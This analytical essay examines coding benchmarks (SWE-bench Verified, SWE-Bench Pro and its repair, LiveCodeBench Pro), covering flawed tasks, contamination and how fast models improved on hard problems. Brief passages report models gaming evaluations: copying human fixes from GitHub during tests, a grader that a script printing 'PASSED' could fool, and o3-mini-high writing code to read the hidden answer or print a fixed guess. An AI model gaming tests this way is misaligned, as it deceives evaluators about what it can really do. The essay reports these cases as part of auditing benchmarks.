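The order of the bands depends on very few tasks. Opus 5 failed three or four of the 194 shortest tasks (the rounded percentages are consistent with both). If it had failed only one, the gain in that band would have been 4.3, more than in the band from one to four hours. Log-odds are this sensitive whenever a success rate is close to 100%. Ending the comparison at Opus 4.8 avoids most of the problem, since its success rates lie between 74% and 93%. The gains up to Opus 4.8 are 1.6, 2.1 and 2.9, in the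 same order.

With only 42 tasks, each one is worth 2.4 percentage points. Comparing two measurements of Opus 4.5 gives a sense of the uncertainty. Anthropic tests its models on the 45 tasks longer than an hour as part of its safety policy, which requires stronger precautions for a model that can reliably do several hours of an engineer's work. The threshold is a success rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 in Anthropic's set-up and 17 in Vals AI's. That difference of four tasks is noticeable for one model, but small compared with the rise from 6 to 41 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 5.

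The time estimates used to sort tasks into bands are also rough. Tasks wrongly placed in a neighbouring band make the bands more alike, which would make slow progress in one band look faster than it is.

Contamination is harder to assess. The tasks come from public projects, so models may have seen the fixes during training. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave two Claude models the text of each issue, without the code, and asked which files needed changing. The models did much better on SWE-bench Verified than on two other collections of issues from popular open-source Python projects. This suggests that the models recalled some of the projects' history, although naming the right file is much easier than writing the fix.

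If models remember fixes from their training data, a group of tasks on which progress is slow could look like one on which progress only started later. A model that remembers a fix may find a four-hour task little harder than a ten-minute one, so the difference in scores between long and short tasks would shrink without any progress on long work. But the fixes for longer tasks are longer and so probably harder to remember, which would widen the difference.

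Results on newer benchmarks give some reason to distrust the last step of the sequence. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the total score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 1.4 in log-odds. Anthropic reports that the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder, related benchmark with less publicly exposed solutions, rose from 69.2% to 79.2% over the same step, or 0.5 in log-odds. The score on DeepSWE, whose makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch to avoid contamination, rose from 59.0% to 68.8%, or 0.4 in log-odds. Part of the discrepancy could come from a wider spread of difficulty in the newer benchmarks, which makes log-odds rise more slowly. But some of the final jump on SWE-bench Verified may be specific to that benchmark.

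None of this makes it likely that scores on the one-to-four-hour tasks rose much more slowly than scores on the rest. They rose more than scores on the shortest tasks in each of the first two periods, and by the summer of 2026 several companies' models had solved nearly all of the one-to-four-hour tasks. It is much less certain that scores rose faster on these tasks than on the shorter ones.

### Tasks that change more than one file

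Dividing the tasks by how many files the human fix changes, as Ganhotra (2024) does in *SWE-Bench Verified ⊊ real-world SWE tasks*, shows an even wider gap than dividing them by time band. The fix changes one file in 429 tasks and several in 71. Amazon Q Developer Agent, which led the public leaderboard on December 25, 2024 with 55.0%, solved 60.6% of the single-file tasks and 21.1% of the multi-file tasks. The other nine systems in the top ten solved between 8.5% and 25.4% of the multi-file tasks.

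Four of the ten systems each solved exactly 237 single-file tasks. Their average scores ranged from 48.6% to 50.0%, and the difference came entirely from the multi-file tasks, of which they solved between 6 and 13. The scores were almost equal even though one system solved more than twice as many multi-file tasks as another.

Multi-file fixes are also rarer in SWE-bench Verified than in related datasets. Ganhotra found them in 14.2% of its tasks, compared with 24.9% of tasks in the original SWE-bench and 50.3% of the tasks that SWE-bench's makers collected for training models. If SWE-bench Verified had the same proportion of multi-file fixes as the training tasks, Amazon's success rates on single-file and multi-file tasks would have produced an overall score of about 41% instead of 55%.

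The number of files changed in the human fix is a poor guide to what a task requires. Ganhotra's follow-up, *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?*, examined the systems' patches. Of the 71 multi-file tasks, 29 had been solved by at least one of the ten systems, and in 20 of those a system had passed the tests by changing only one file. The human fix for one task, from the testing tool pytest, changes two files, but all ten systems passed without changing the second.

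Those patches may be worse than the human ones, for instance because they repair one symptom and leave related code inconsistent, or they may be simpler and just as good. Ganhotra leaves this open, since only someone who knows the project could judge. Counting the files in the AI systems' patches doesn't show which is true either. One patch for the documentation generator Sphinx contained 31 files, nearly all of them test pages and other leftovers from the agent's experiments.

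The split between single-file and multi-file tasks has since lost most of its importance for this benchmark. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in Vals AI's evaluation. Even if all 15 were multi-file tasks, it would have solved 56 of the 71 multi-file tasks, or 79%. No system in the top ten of December 2024 had solved more than 18 of them. Success on multi-file tasks has therefore risen, but we would need to know which 15 tasks Opus 5 failed to tell whether it rose as fast as success on single-file tasks.

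### A forecast ceiling of less than 80%

In late 2025 the total score itself seemed to be levelling off. That November, a contributor to an internet forum fitted S-shaped curves to the scores on four benchmark rankings, SWE-bench Verified among them. The curves had the form

S(t) = L × F((t − m) / w),

where t is the date, F is a standard S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, m is the date of the steepest rise and w sets how gradual the rise is. L is the ceiling that the score approaches. Instead of fixing L at 100%, the contributor let the data determine it, and in every case the best fit put it below 80%.

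One possible explanation was that more than a fifth of the tasks had no acceptable solution. The contributor thought that figure was far too high, and Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. The contributor therefore concluded that AI progress was slowing down.

The idea behind fitting such a curve is sound. If the logarithms of the task lengths follow a bell curve and the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the horizon moves through the bell curve at constant speed. The score then traces a symmetric S, taking as long to rise from 50% to 90% as it took from 10% to 50%. If the top half of the S takes longer than the bottom half, progress has slowed. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates how long tasks take humans from the pattern of tasks that AI models solve, gives some support to the bell curve assumption. The logarithms of its estimates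 for SWE-bench Verified roughly follow a bell curve, with most tasks taking around 4 to 15 minutes and a few as long as 64 hours.

A flattening total score could mean that progress has slowed on all tasks, that it is slow only on the hard tasks still unsolved, or that the remaining tasks are faulty. Splitting the score by task length helps to tell these apart. Between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the success rate rose from 88% to 90% on the shortest tasks, stayed at 75% in the next band, and rose from 40% to 43% on tasks that take one to four hours. There was little progress in any band, so the slowdown was not specific to the hardest tasks.

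A short pause can also change the estimated ceiling a lot. The table below compares two logistic curves that pass through the scores of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one with a ceiling of 100% and the other with a ceiling of 80%. The second column gives the best score by a model released in the month shown.

| Date | Best score at Vals AI | Curve with a ceiling of 100% | Curve with a ceiling of 80% |
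|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| November 2025 | 76.4% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| February 2026 | 78.8% | 82.5% | 78.9% |
| July 2026 | 97.0% | 89.8% | 79.9% |

A curve that fits a few months of results very well can still be a poor guide to later ones. In February 2026 the lower ceiling looked almost exactly right. In July the best score was 17 points above it, and 7 points above even the curve with no artificial limit. The log-odds of the best total score rose more than twice as fast per month from November to July as they had from August to November.

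Forum users drew the opposite kind of conclusion in April 2026, when Anthropic reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6. One user converted both scores to time horizons, again assuming that the logarithms of task lengths follow a bell curve, and got 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. Taken literally, these figures mean that the horizon doubled every 24 days. Others objected that models had probably memorised parts of the benchmark, and that Opus 4.6 had been much better than Opus 4.5 in other tests but no better on this one. The user who made the calculation had never published the full method, because the horizons derived from such high scores could be almost anything unless we know how many of the tasks are solvable.

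## How many of the remaining failures are the benchmark's fault?

Some tasks are flawed, meaning that their grading rejects correct solutions or accepts wrong ones. A weak model fails mostly sound tasks, because most tasks are sound. As models improve, they solve more of the sound tasks but keep failing those that reject correct solutions, so flawed tasks make up a growing share of the failures. If a share f of the tasks rejects every correct solution and a model solves a share p of the rest, the flawed share of its failures is

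f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)).

The table shows how this share grows when 10% of the tasks are flawed.

| Success on sound tasks | Total score | Flawed share of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 92% |

If someone tracked the unsolved tasks at the bottom of this table over time, they would see even the best models hardly improve. This would look like a limit of the models, although most of these tasks have no acceptable solution. Tests that accept wrong solutions instead raise the score, and they are harder to notice because people have less reason to inspect a task that models solve.

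### Two estimates for SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether faulty tasks were the reason. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the problems they reported. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

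In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details that the description doesn't specify. One of these tasks, from the Python code checker pylint, is to show type hints in generated diagrams. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check behaviour beyond what is described. For example, the description of a task from the mathematics library SymPy covers one bug in a function for modular arithmetic, but the human fix resolved three bugs and the tests cover all of them. The remaining seven tasks have various other faults.

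The 2024 screening was meant to remove such tasks. One example OpenAI gave at the time was a task in the original SWE-bench whose hidden test requires a warning with exactly the right wording. The developers had settled on that wording in a discussion that the model can't see.

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, not counting any flawed tasks among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Brand and Denain made a lower estimate of 5% to 10% for Epoch AI in June 2025. They found 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved, the figure would be 10%.

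The choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's group included tasks that o3 sometimes solved, so it should have had a smaller share of flawed tasks than a group that five systems had all failed. Brand and Denain weren't lenient either. They called one task invalid because its description mentions only negative hours while its tests also cover negative minutes. OpenAI's reviewers may have found more flaws because at least six of them examined each task. Engineers also often disagree about whether a test is fair, as the benchmark's original annotators did. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website but still gives the estimate of 5% to 10%.

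### How do models pass faulty tests?

At least 67 of the 82 tasks can be passed, because Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's evaluation. If none of the 82 could be passed, no model could score above 83.6%.

One reason is that the audit counted tasks that are very hard to pass as well as impossible ones. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't give, a correct solution passes only if it happens to use that name. But luck alone can't explain the result, because a model that passes 67 of the 82 tasks with one attempt at each has met the unstated requirements about four times in five.

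Models could do this by guessing well. In a Hacker News discussion of the audit, the user jmalicki suggested that Claude might be better at predicting which function names a project would use. A model could also notice the two other bugs in the SymPy function and fix them without being asked. This would be a real skill, but a different one from solving the problem as described.

Models could also have learned the requirements from their training data. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and inferred that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

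OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every task, over up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three produced details from some human fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a changed line of code when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 could see the human fix while prompting, so OpenAI used a second model to check that its prompts hadn't revealed too much. The test shows contamination on some tasks but doesn't measure how many points it adds to a score.

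*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) compared models' memory of SWE-bench Verified with their memory of similar tasks. In one experiment, which resembles that of Prathifkumar and colleagues, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to name a file that the human fix had changed, without seeing the code. In another, the researchers deleted the functions that the fix had changed, asked models to write them again, and measured how many sequences of five tokens (words or fragments of words) in the new code also occurred in the human version.

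| Source of the tasks | Models naming a correct file | Highest overlap with the human code |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 34.9% |
| Other tasks in the original SWE-bench | 57–71% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50–68% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects | up to 53% | 13.9% |

About a quarter of the issues mention a file path or an import that gives the answer away, but the pattern in the first experiment remained when Liang and colleagues left those issues out. The decline from the first row to the third suggests that models remember particular tasks and not just the projects. But the tasks also differ in other ways. OpenAI had screened the Verified tasks for clear descriptions, which would make the right file easier to name. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) likewise argues that a lower score on a newer benchmark doesn't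 isolate the effect of memory, because the tasks change too.

In a third experiment, models saw only the lines of code before a change and had to continue them. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Liang and colleagues ran this experiment only on Verified tasks, so it is unclear how often a model could match a short change by chance.

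### Does contamination explain the high scores?

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how contamination affects success rates. They first tested whether a model could complete distinctive snippets from a project, as evidence that it had trained on that project. They then checked whether the human fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If both were true, they counted the task as contaminated for that model. By this test, only 174 of the 500 tasks were uncontaminated for most of the leading models.

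The ten leading submissions had success rates 5% to 12% lower on those tasks than on the whole benchmark, in relative terms. In the band from one to four hours, their rates were 20% to 29% lower. If this is right, part of the progress on longer tasks in the previous section came from memorization. But only 25 tasks remained in that band, or 21 for GPT-5, and the drop amounts to about two tasks per submission. The ten results are also far from independent, because seven used models from the Claude 4 family.

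The relative drop in score on uncontaminated tasks shrank from 42.5% for a model from 2023 to 5.2% for one from 2025. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models rely less on memory. Some of the decrease occurs because a model that solves nearly everything has little room to do worse on the uncontaminated tasks. But memory alone can't explain the rise in scores, because success on the uncontaminated tasks rose by a larger percentage than success on the contaminated ones.

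Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview's large lead over Opus 4.6. It used another Claude model to compare each solution with the human fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised. It then removed every task on which any of its models had produced a suspicious solution. At Anthropic's main threshold for suspicion, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks, and Mythos Preview's lead narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had probably memorised some of the harder tasks.

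This filter checks for solutions that resemble the human fix. A model that remembered only a required parameter and wrote the rest itself could go undetected, and remembering that much is enough to pass many flawed tasks. The details missing from a task's description are often available in the project's public history. Memory therefore plausibly accounts for many of the passes on flawed tasks but only a small part of the overall rise in scores. Supplying the missing requirements and running the models again, as researchers did for SWE-Bench Pro, would show whether the remaining failures on such tasks come from the descriptions.

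### The successor had the same problem

The data company Scale AI released *SWE-Bench Pro* in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. The public tasks come from projects whose licences make AI companies less likely to train on them, and others come from private commercial code. The human fixes average 107 lines across four files, and people rewrote the task descriptions to include a list of requirements. GPT-5 had the highest score, 23.3%, although top models were already scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

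Within eight months, the best score on the public tasks had risen to 80.3%. OpenAI, which had recommended the benchmark in February 2026, audited it that summer. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%, and it withdrew its recommendation.

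Many of the faults were the same as in SWE-bench Verified, such as overly strict tests and missing requirements. Some task descriptions were misleading. OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if their tests covered too little of the requested change, which lets incomplete solutions pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents' for 4.1%. Because some broken tasks are too easy to pass, a 30% share of broken tasks doesn't imply a 70% ceiling on scores.

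Models could also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. This differs from contamination, in which a model remembers the fix from training.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

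In October 2026, researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired version of the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. In total, they changed or removed 480 tasks, or 66%. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something that the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
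| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away part of the tests or solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 66% figure makes the original benchmark look worse than it was. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. Excluding those leaves 257 tasks (35%), close to the 249 that OpenAI's engineers identified.

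After two earlier rounds of repairs, Dan and colleagues searched for defects in two ways. First, an AI agent compared each task's instruction with the tests and the human fix, and a person reviewed its findings. This search flagged 161 tasks. Second, they ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in two harnesses, and another model judged whether the model or the task was at fault for each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first search had missed. Some defects show up only when a capable model writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

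In one such case, from the security scanner Vuls, the model had to report the names of installed macOS applications. If an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test expected "Sample", without ".app". The instruction didn't mention removing the ending, and two of the four configurations reported "Sample.app" and failed. The repaired instruction includes this rule.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks. Each instruction had to state any behaviour the tests checked, without revealing how the human fix achieved it. The engineers didn't rewrite tests to match an instruction, and they discarded tasks with faulty tests. One discarded task, from the software tool Flipt, would have accepted a cache function that always reported failure.

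Dan and colleagues accepted a repair only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, passed the hidden tests with a solution written from the new instruction alone. This checks whether the instruction now contains enough information, which a reviewer who already knows the answer can easily misjudge.

They also made cheating harder. Before they cut off network access, one leading model had copied human fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those. Models can now reach only the server that runs them. The grading software applies each model's patch to a fresh copy of the project, because in the original set-up a program could get full marks by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED".

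### Almost no failures left

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 87.2%. At least one leading system solved each task, so none is impossible.

Anthropic had reported 79.2% for Opus 5 on the original benchmark, or about 152 failures. If all 89 discarded tasks had been among those failures and nothing else had changed, its score would have risen to only 90%. About 59 further tasks must have gone from failure to success, although the comparison is inexact because the test set-ups differed. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every configuration had failed 18 of them before the repair, and all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18 afterwards. In these tasks, the models could do the work once they were given the missing requirements,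 which they had been unable to guess or remember.

For the strongest models, most of the remaining failures on SWE-Bench Pro were probably the benchmark's fault. But the repairs may have overcorrected a little, because a more detailed instruction can make a task easier as well as fairer, and 15 of the instructions received rewording or extra implementation detail that fixed no defect. The failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 also received special attention in the search for defects, which could have favoured those two models. And since the original fixes for the tasks are public and older than the models, Dan and colleagues can't rule out that models memorised some of them.

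### The 51-task hard split

Because so many systems scored close to 100%, Dan and colleagues also published a hard split, a subset of the hardest tasks with its own score. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it across several runs. Of the 54 candidates, 51 remained after expert review. The table shows results for six of the systems, with the last column calculated from the other two.

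| System | All 642 tasks | Hard split (51 tasks) | Other 591 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 50 solved | 588 solved |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 45 solved | 581 solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 46 solved | 576 solved |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 30 solved | 579 solved |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 45 solved | 553 solved |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 29 solved | 548 solved |

GPT-6 Astra solved 16 more of the hard tasks than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the two are practically tied on the other 591. Their total scores differ by only two points. Gemini even scores higher overall than Sonnet 5, which solved 15 more hard tasks than Gemini but failed more of the easier ones.

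Part of Gemini's deficit could come from the time limit. Each system had 50 minutes per task, and Gemini reached the limit in 78 runs. It passed 65 of those anyway, so the limit could explain at most 13 of its 33 failures. The choice of harness also affects some models' scores. Inkling solved 29 hard tasks with the mini-swe-agent harness, 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, while Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 with each.

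Dan and colleagues chose the tasks in the split because models had failed them, which selects for bad luck and flaws in the tasks as well as real difficulty. They edited 39 of the 51 instructions after making the selection, so some of the original failures may have come from defects that no longer exist. The weaker systems still fail many of the repaired tasks, but Opus 5 fails only one. The split therefore shows a gap between current systems rather than a set of tasks beyond the reach of AI.

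## Which kinds of competition problem did models learn last?

Dan and colleagues had to identify the hardest tasks in SWE-Bench Pro by looking at which ones AI models failed. In competitive programming, contestants write programs for short, self-contained problems, and each program must give the right output on hidden tests within a time limit. Because many people attempt the same problems, organisers can rate each problem's difficulty by which people solved it rather than which models failed it. Experts can also label the kind of thinking each problem requires.

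### Difficulty ratings and expert labels

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects 584 problems published up to April 25, 2025, mainly from the contest website Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students. To limit contamination, the researchers captured the problems during the contests, before any solutions were online.

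Codeforces rates contestants and problems on the same scale. A contestant with rating r solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

This is the one-parameter model from item response theory in different units, where 174 rating points equal one unit of log-odds. Zheng and colleagues count problems rated up to 2000 as easy, those from 2000 to 3000 as medium and those above 3000 as hard. More than 99.9% of participants fail to solve the hard problems.

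Olympiad medallists also tagged each problem by topic, and at least one other expert checked the tags. They grouped the topics by what a solver mainly needs.

- **Knowledge-heavy** problems are much easier for someone who knows the right technique. One example asks how few digits of a short string of zeros and ones must change for it to appear inside a longer string. Checking every position separately takes too long, but the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, counts the mismatches at all positions together.
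- **Logic-heavy** problems require a long, careful derivation. One asks for the number of ways to divide up to 200 numbers into groups so that the differences between each group's largest and smallest number add up to no more than a limit. The solver goes through the sorted numbers, keeping track of how many groups are still open and the total so far, and must find a way to write that total so that it never becomes negative.
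- **Observation-heavy** problems depend on one insight, after which the program is short. In one, two players take turns painting over pairs of neighbouring red and blue cells, and the task is to predict the winner. The player whose colour has more cells wins. If the numbers are equal, the winner depends on the lengths of the stretches where the colours alternate, through a pattern that repeats every 34 cells.

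The grouping isn't always clear-cut. Zheng and colleagues list binary search as observation-heavy in their table of topics but treat it as logic-heavy when they discuss the results.

### The results of June 2025

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones, with one attempt each and no tools. None of the 20 entries solved a hard problem. o4-mini-high scored 80.2% on the older and easier LiveCodeBench, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

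The 0% that o4-mini-high scored on the hard problems is expected from its overall rating of 2116. By the formula above, a contestant with that rating solves a problem of difficulty 3000 about once in 160 attempts, and harder problems less often. The result therefore can't show whether models improved more slowly on hard problems or only started solving them later.

Comparing topics by success rate is misleading because some topics have harder problems. o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems tagged "two pointers" but only 37% of those involving segment trees, a data structure. The segment tree problems were harder for people, with an average difficulty of 2629, compared with 1777 for the two pointers problems. After adjusting for difficulty, o4-mini-high had a higher rating on segment trees (2495) than on two pointers (1923).

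By this measure, models were strong on most knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy topics. Most models fell below 1500 in game theory, greedy problems (solved by always taking the best-looking next step), constructive problems (which ask for an object with given properties), and ad hoc problems (which fit no standard method). These ratings measure how far models lag behind people. Ad hoc problems have an average difficulty of only 1578, and a model rated 1500 would solve 39% of problems at that level, about the same as o4-mini-high's success rate on segment trees.

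o4-mini-high's own rating fell to about 1500 on interactive problems, in which a program must ask questions to discover hidden information. A related model, o3-mini-high, sometimes hardly tried on these. For one problem from a 2025 ICPC championship, it wrote a program that would read the hidden answer if the judging system happened to supply it, and otherwise print a fixed guess. In another attempt at the same problem, it settled on a dummy solution after less than a minute. Some of the weakness on interactive problems may therefore come from giving up early.

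The medallists also reviewed, line by line, 125 failed submissions from o3-mini and 125 from people with similar ratings. o3-mini made 34 more errors than people did in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in implementing them. 45 more of its programs failed the examples in the problem statement, but people could run those examples before submitting and o3-mini couldn't. Both samples contain only failures, so they can't be used to compare how often o3-mini and people fail.

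Comparisons of models with and without extended reasoning give the strongest early evidence that models might improve slowly on observation-heavy problems. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was rated nearly 1,400 points higher than its V3 model in combinatorics (8 units of log-odds) and about 700 points higher on segment trees (4 units). In game theory, R1's gain was among the smallest, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with reasoning than without. Zheng and colleagues left open whether reasoning methods are inherently limited on these problems or would bring large gains once reasoning passed some threshold.

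Allowing ten attempts instead of one helped more, raising the rating of o4-mini-medium from 1793 to 2334. Game theory, greedy problems and problems with many special cases were among the five topics that gained most, probably because a solver can often guess the key insight. Tools could also help, because a model that can run code can work out small cases by brute force and look for a pattern. A person would find the 34-cell cycle in the painting game the same way. A better harness could therefore reduce the lag without changing the model.

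### Progress on the hard problems

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares o4-mini-high with a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, on two sets of problems from LiveCodeBench Pro.

| Problems | o4-mini-high | GPT-5.2 (high) | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, easy | 85.4% | 96.6% | 1.6 |
| First set, medium | 51.7% | 75.0% | 1.0 |
| First set, hard | 0% | 5.9% | – |
| Second set, easy | 84.5% | 91.8% | 0.7 |
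| Second set, medium | 29.8% | 59.6% | 1.2 |
| Second set, hard | 0% | 23.1% | – |

Medium problems gained less than easy ones in the first set and more in the second, so neither band was consistently slower. The rate of improvement on hard problems can't be measured because it starts from 0%. But GPT-5.2's Codeforces rating of 2590 predicts a success rate of at most 8.6% on problems rated above 3000. The percentages in the table are consistent with it solving one of 17 hard problems in one set and three of 13 in the other. That is four of 30 in total, when its rating predicts at most two or three. In this small sample, models seem to have started solving hard problems late rather than improved on them slowly.

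Ratings have risen further since. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page that collects published scores, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887 in 2026. A contestant with that rating would solve about a third of problems rated 3000. But comparisons over time are rough because the problems change. In the first half of 2025, o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 on newer contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that organisers may have begun choosing problems that models find hard, to discourage cheating. If so, a benchmark that keeps adding new contests increasingly tests models on their weakest topics, and its scores understate progress.

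AI systems reached medal level in contests while their scores on hard problems were still close to zero. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), published in the same month as LiveCodeBench Pro, reports that the best models reached silver-medal level on past IOI problems and gold-medal level on past ICPC World Finals. That August, OpenAI claimed a result equivalent to sixth place among human contestants at IOI 2025. *FAIR* (2025) contrasts this with GPT-5-high's score of 5.9% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems.

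One reason for the contrast is that contest systems often get many attempts. The system in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC World Finals, enough for a gold medal, but it had up to 100 submissions per problem for eight of them and more for the other two. Results from a single attempt are less impressive. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 one attempt at each of three IOI tasks, at medium reasoning effort, and the model had an advantage over the human contestants on only one. The contestants could submit up to 50 times per task. Medals and placings also don't show which kinds of problem a system failed.

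### Three number theory problems

The best models now fail few of the easier problems. The top score on the original LiveCodeBench is 90.5%, and Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) no longer includes new models because the benchmark is saturated. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 13 models on 99 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Each model had one attempt per problem in each of seven programming languages. On the 33 problems that LeetCode classes as hard, the eight models with the highest overall scores passed 94% to 99% of their attempts. The small model GPT-5.4-mini passed 73%.

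GPT-5.4-mini passed only five of its 21 attempts at number theory (24%), but those attempts covered just three problems, each in seven languages. The attempts are far from independent, because a model got the same verdict on a problem in every language about 90% of the time. Replacing one problem with another could change the pass rate by 33 percentage points.

Number theory was also the lowest or joint-lowest category for every other model, including GPT-6 Astra, which passed 90% of its attempts there. Its two failures in that category were its only ones in 693 attempts on the whole set. A single awkward problem could explain the shared pattern. Rua and colleagues present the category results as observations rather than established findings. They chose problems on which fast and slow solutions differ most in running time, so the three number theory problems may not be typical of the field.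 The models have also almost certainly seen all 99 problems in training, so their high scores are weak evidence of how they would do on new problems.

### Did observation-heavy problems catch up?

The medallists' ratings by topic cover only models released by April 2025. The later results above are either split by difficulty or combined into one score.

High scores still limit how far some topics can lag. Greedy problems make up 28% of LiveCodeBench Pro and are easier than average. If they were also 28% of the easy problems in the two sets above, GPT-5.2 must have solved at least 88% of the easy greedy problems in the first set and 71% in the second, even if all its failures were greedy problems. For medium problems, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 11% in the first set and zero in the second. GPT-5.2 has therefore largely learned easy greedy problems, but its scores show little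 about how well it solves harder ones.

*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison of topics over a short period. The study tested 34 models on 403 problems from 72 olympiad contests held between 2023 and 2025, and counted the best of eight attempts. GPT-5 outperformed 82% of human contestants on average and would have won gold in half the contests. The table compares GPT-5 with o3-mini-high, released about six months earlier. The counts were calculated from the published percentages, and the labels come from LiveCodeBench Pro. A problem can appear under several topics.

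| Topic | Label | Problems | Solved by o3-mini-high | Solved by GPT-5 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment tree | Knowledge | 39 | 11 | 22 | 1.2 |
| Data structures | Knowledge | 83 | 32 | 55 | 1.1 |
| Graph theory | Knowledge | 54 | 21 | 36 | 1.1 |
| Tree | Knowledge | 24 | 5 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Implementation | Knowledge | 39 | 25 | 28 | 0.4 |
| Number theory | Logic | 17 | 7 | 11 | 1.0 |
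| Combinatorics | Logic | 17 | 8 | 11 | 0.7 |
| Dynamic programming | Logic | 64 | 22 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics | Logic | 14 | 10 | 10 | 0.0 |
| Greedy | Observation | 35 | 13 | 21 | 0.9 |
| Binary search | Observation | 31 | 13 | 17 | 0.5 |
| Ad hoc | Observation | 23 | 8 | 10 | 0.4 |

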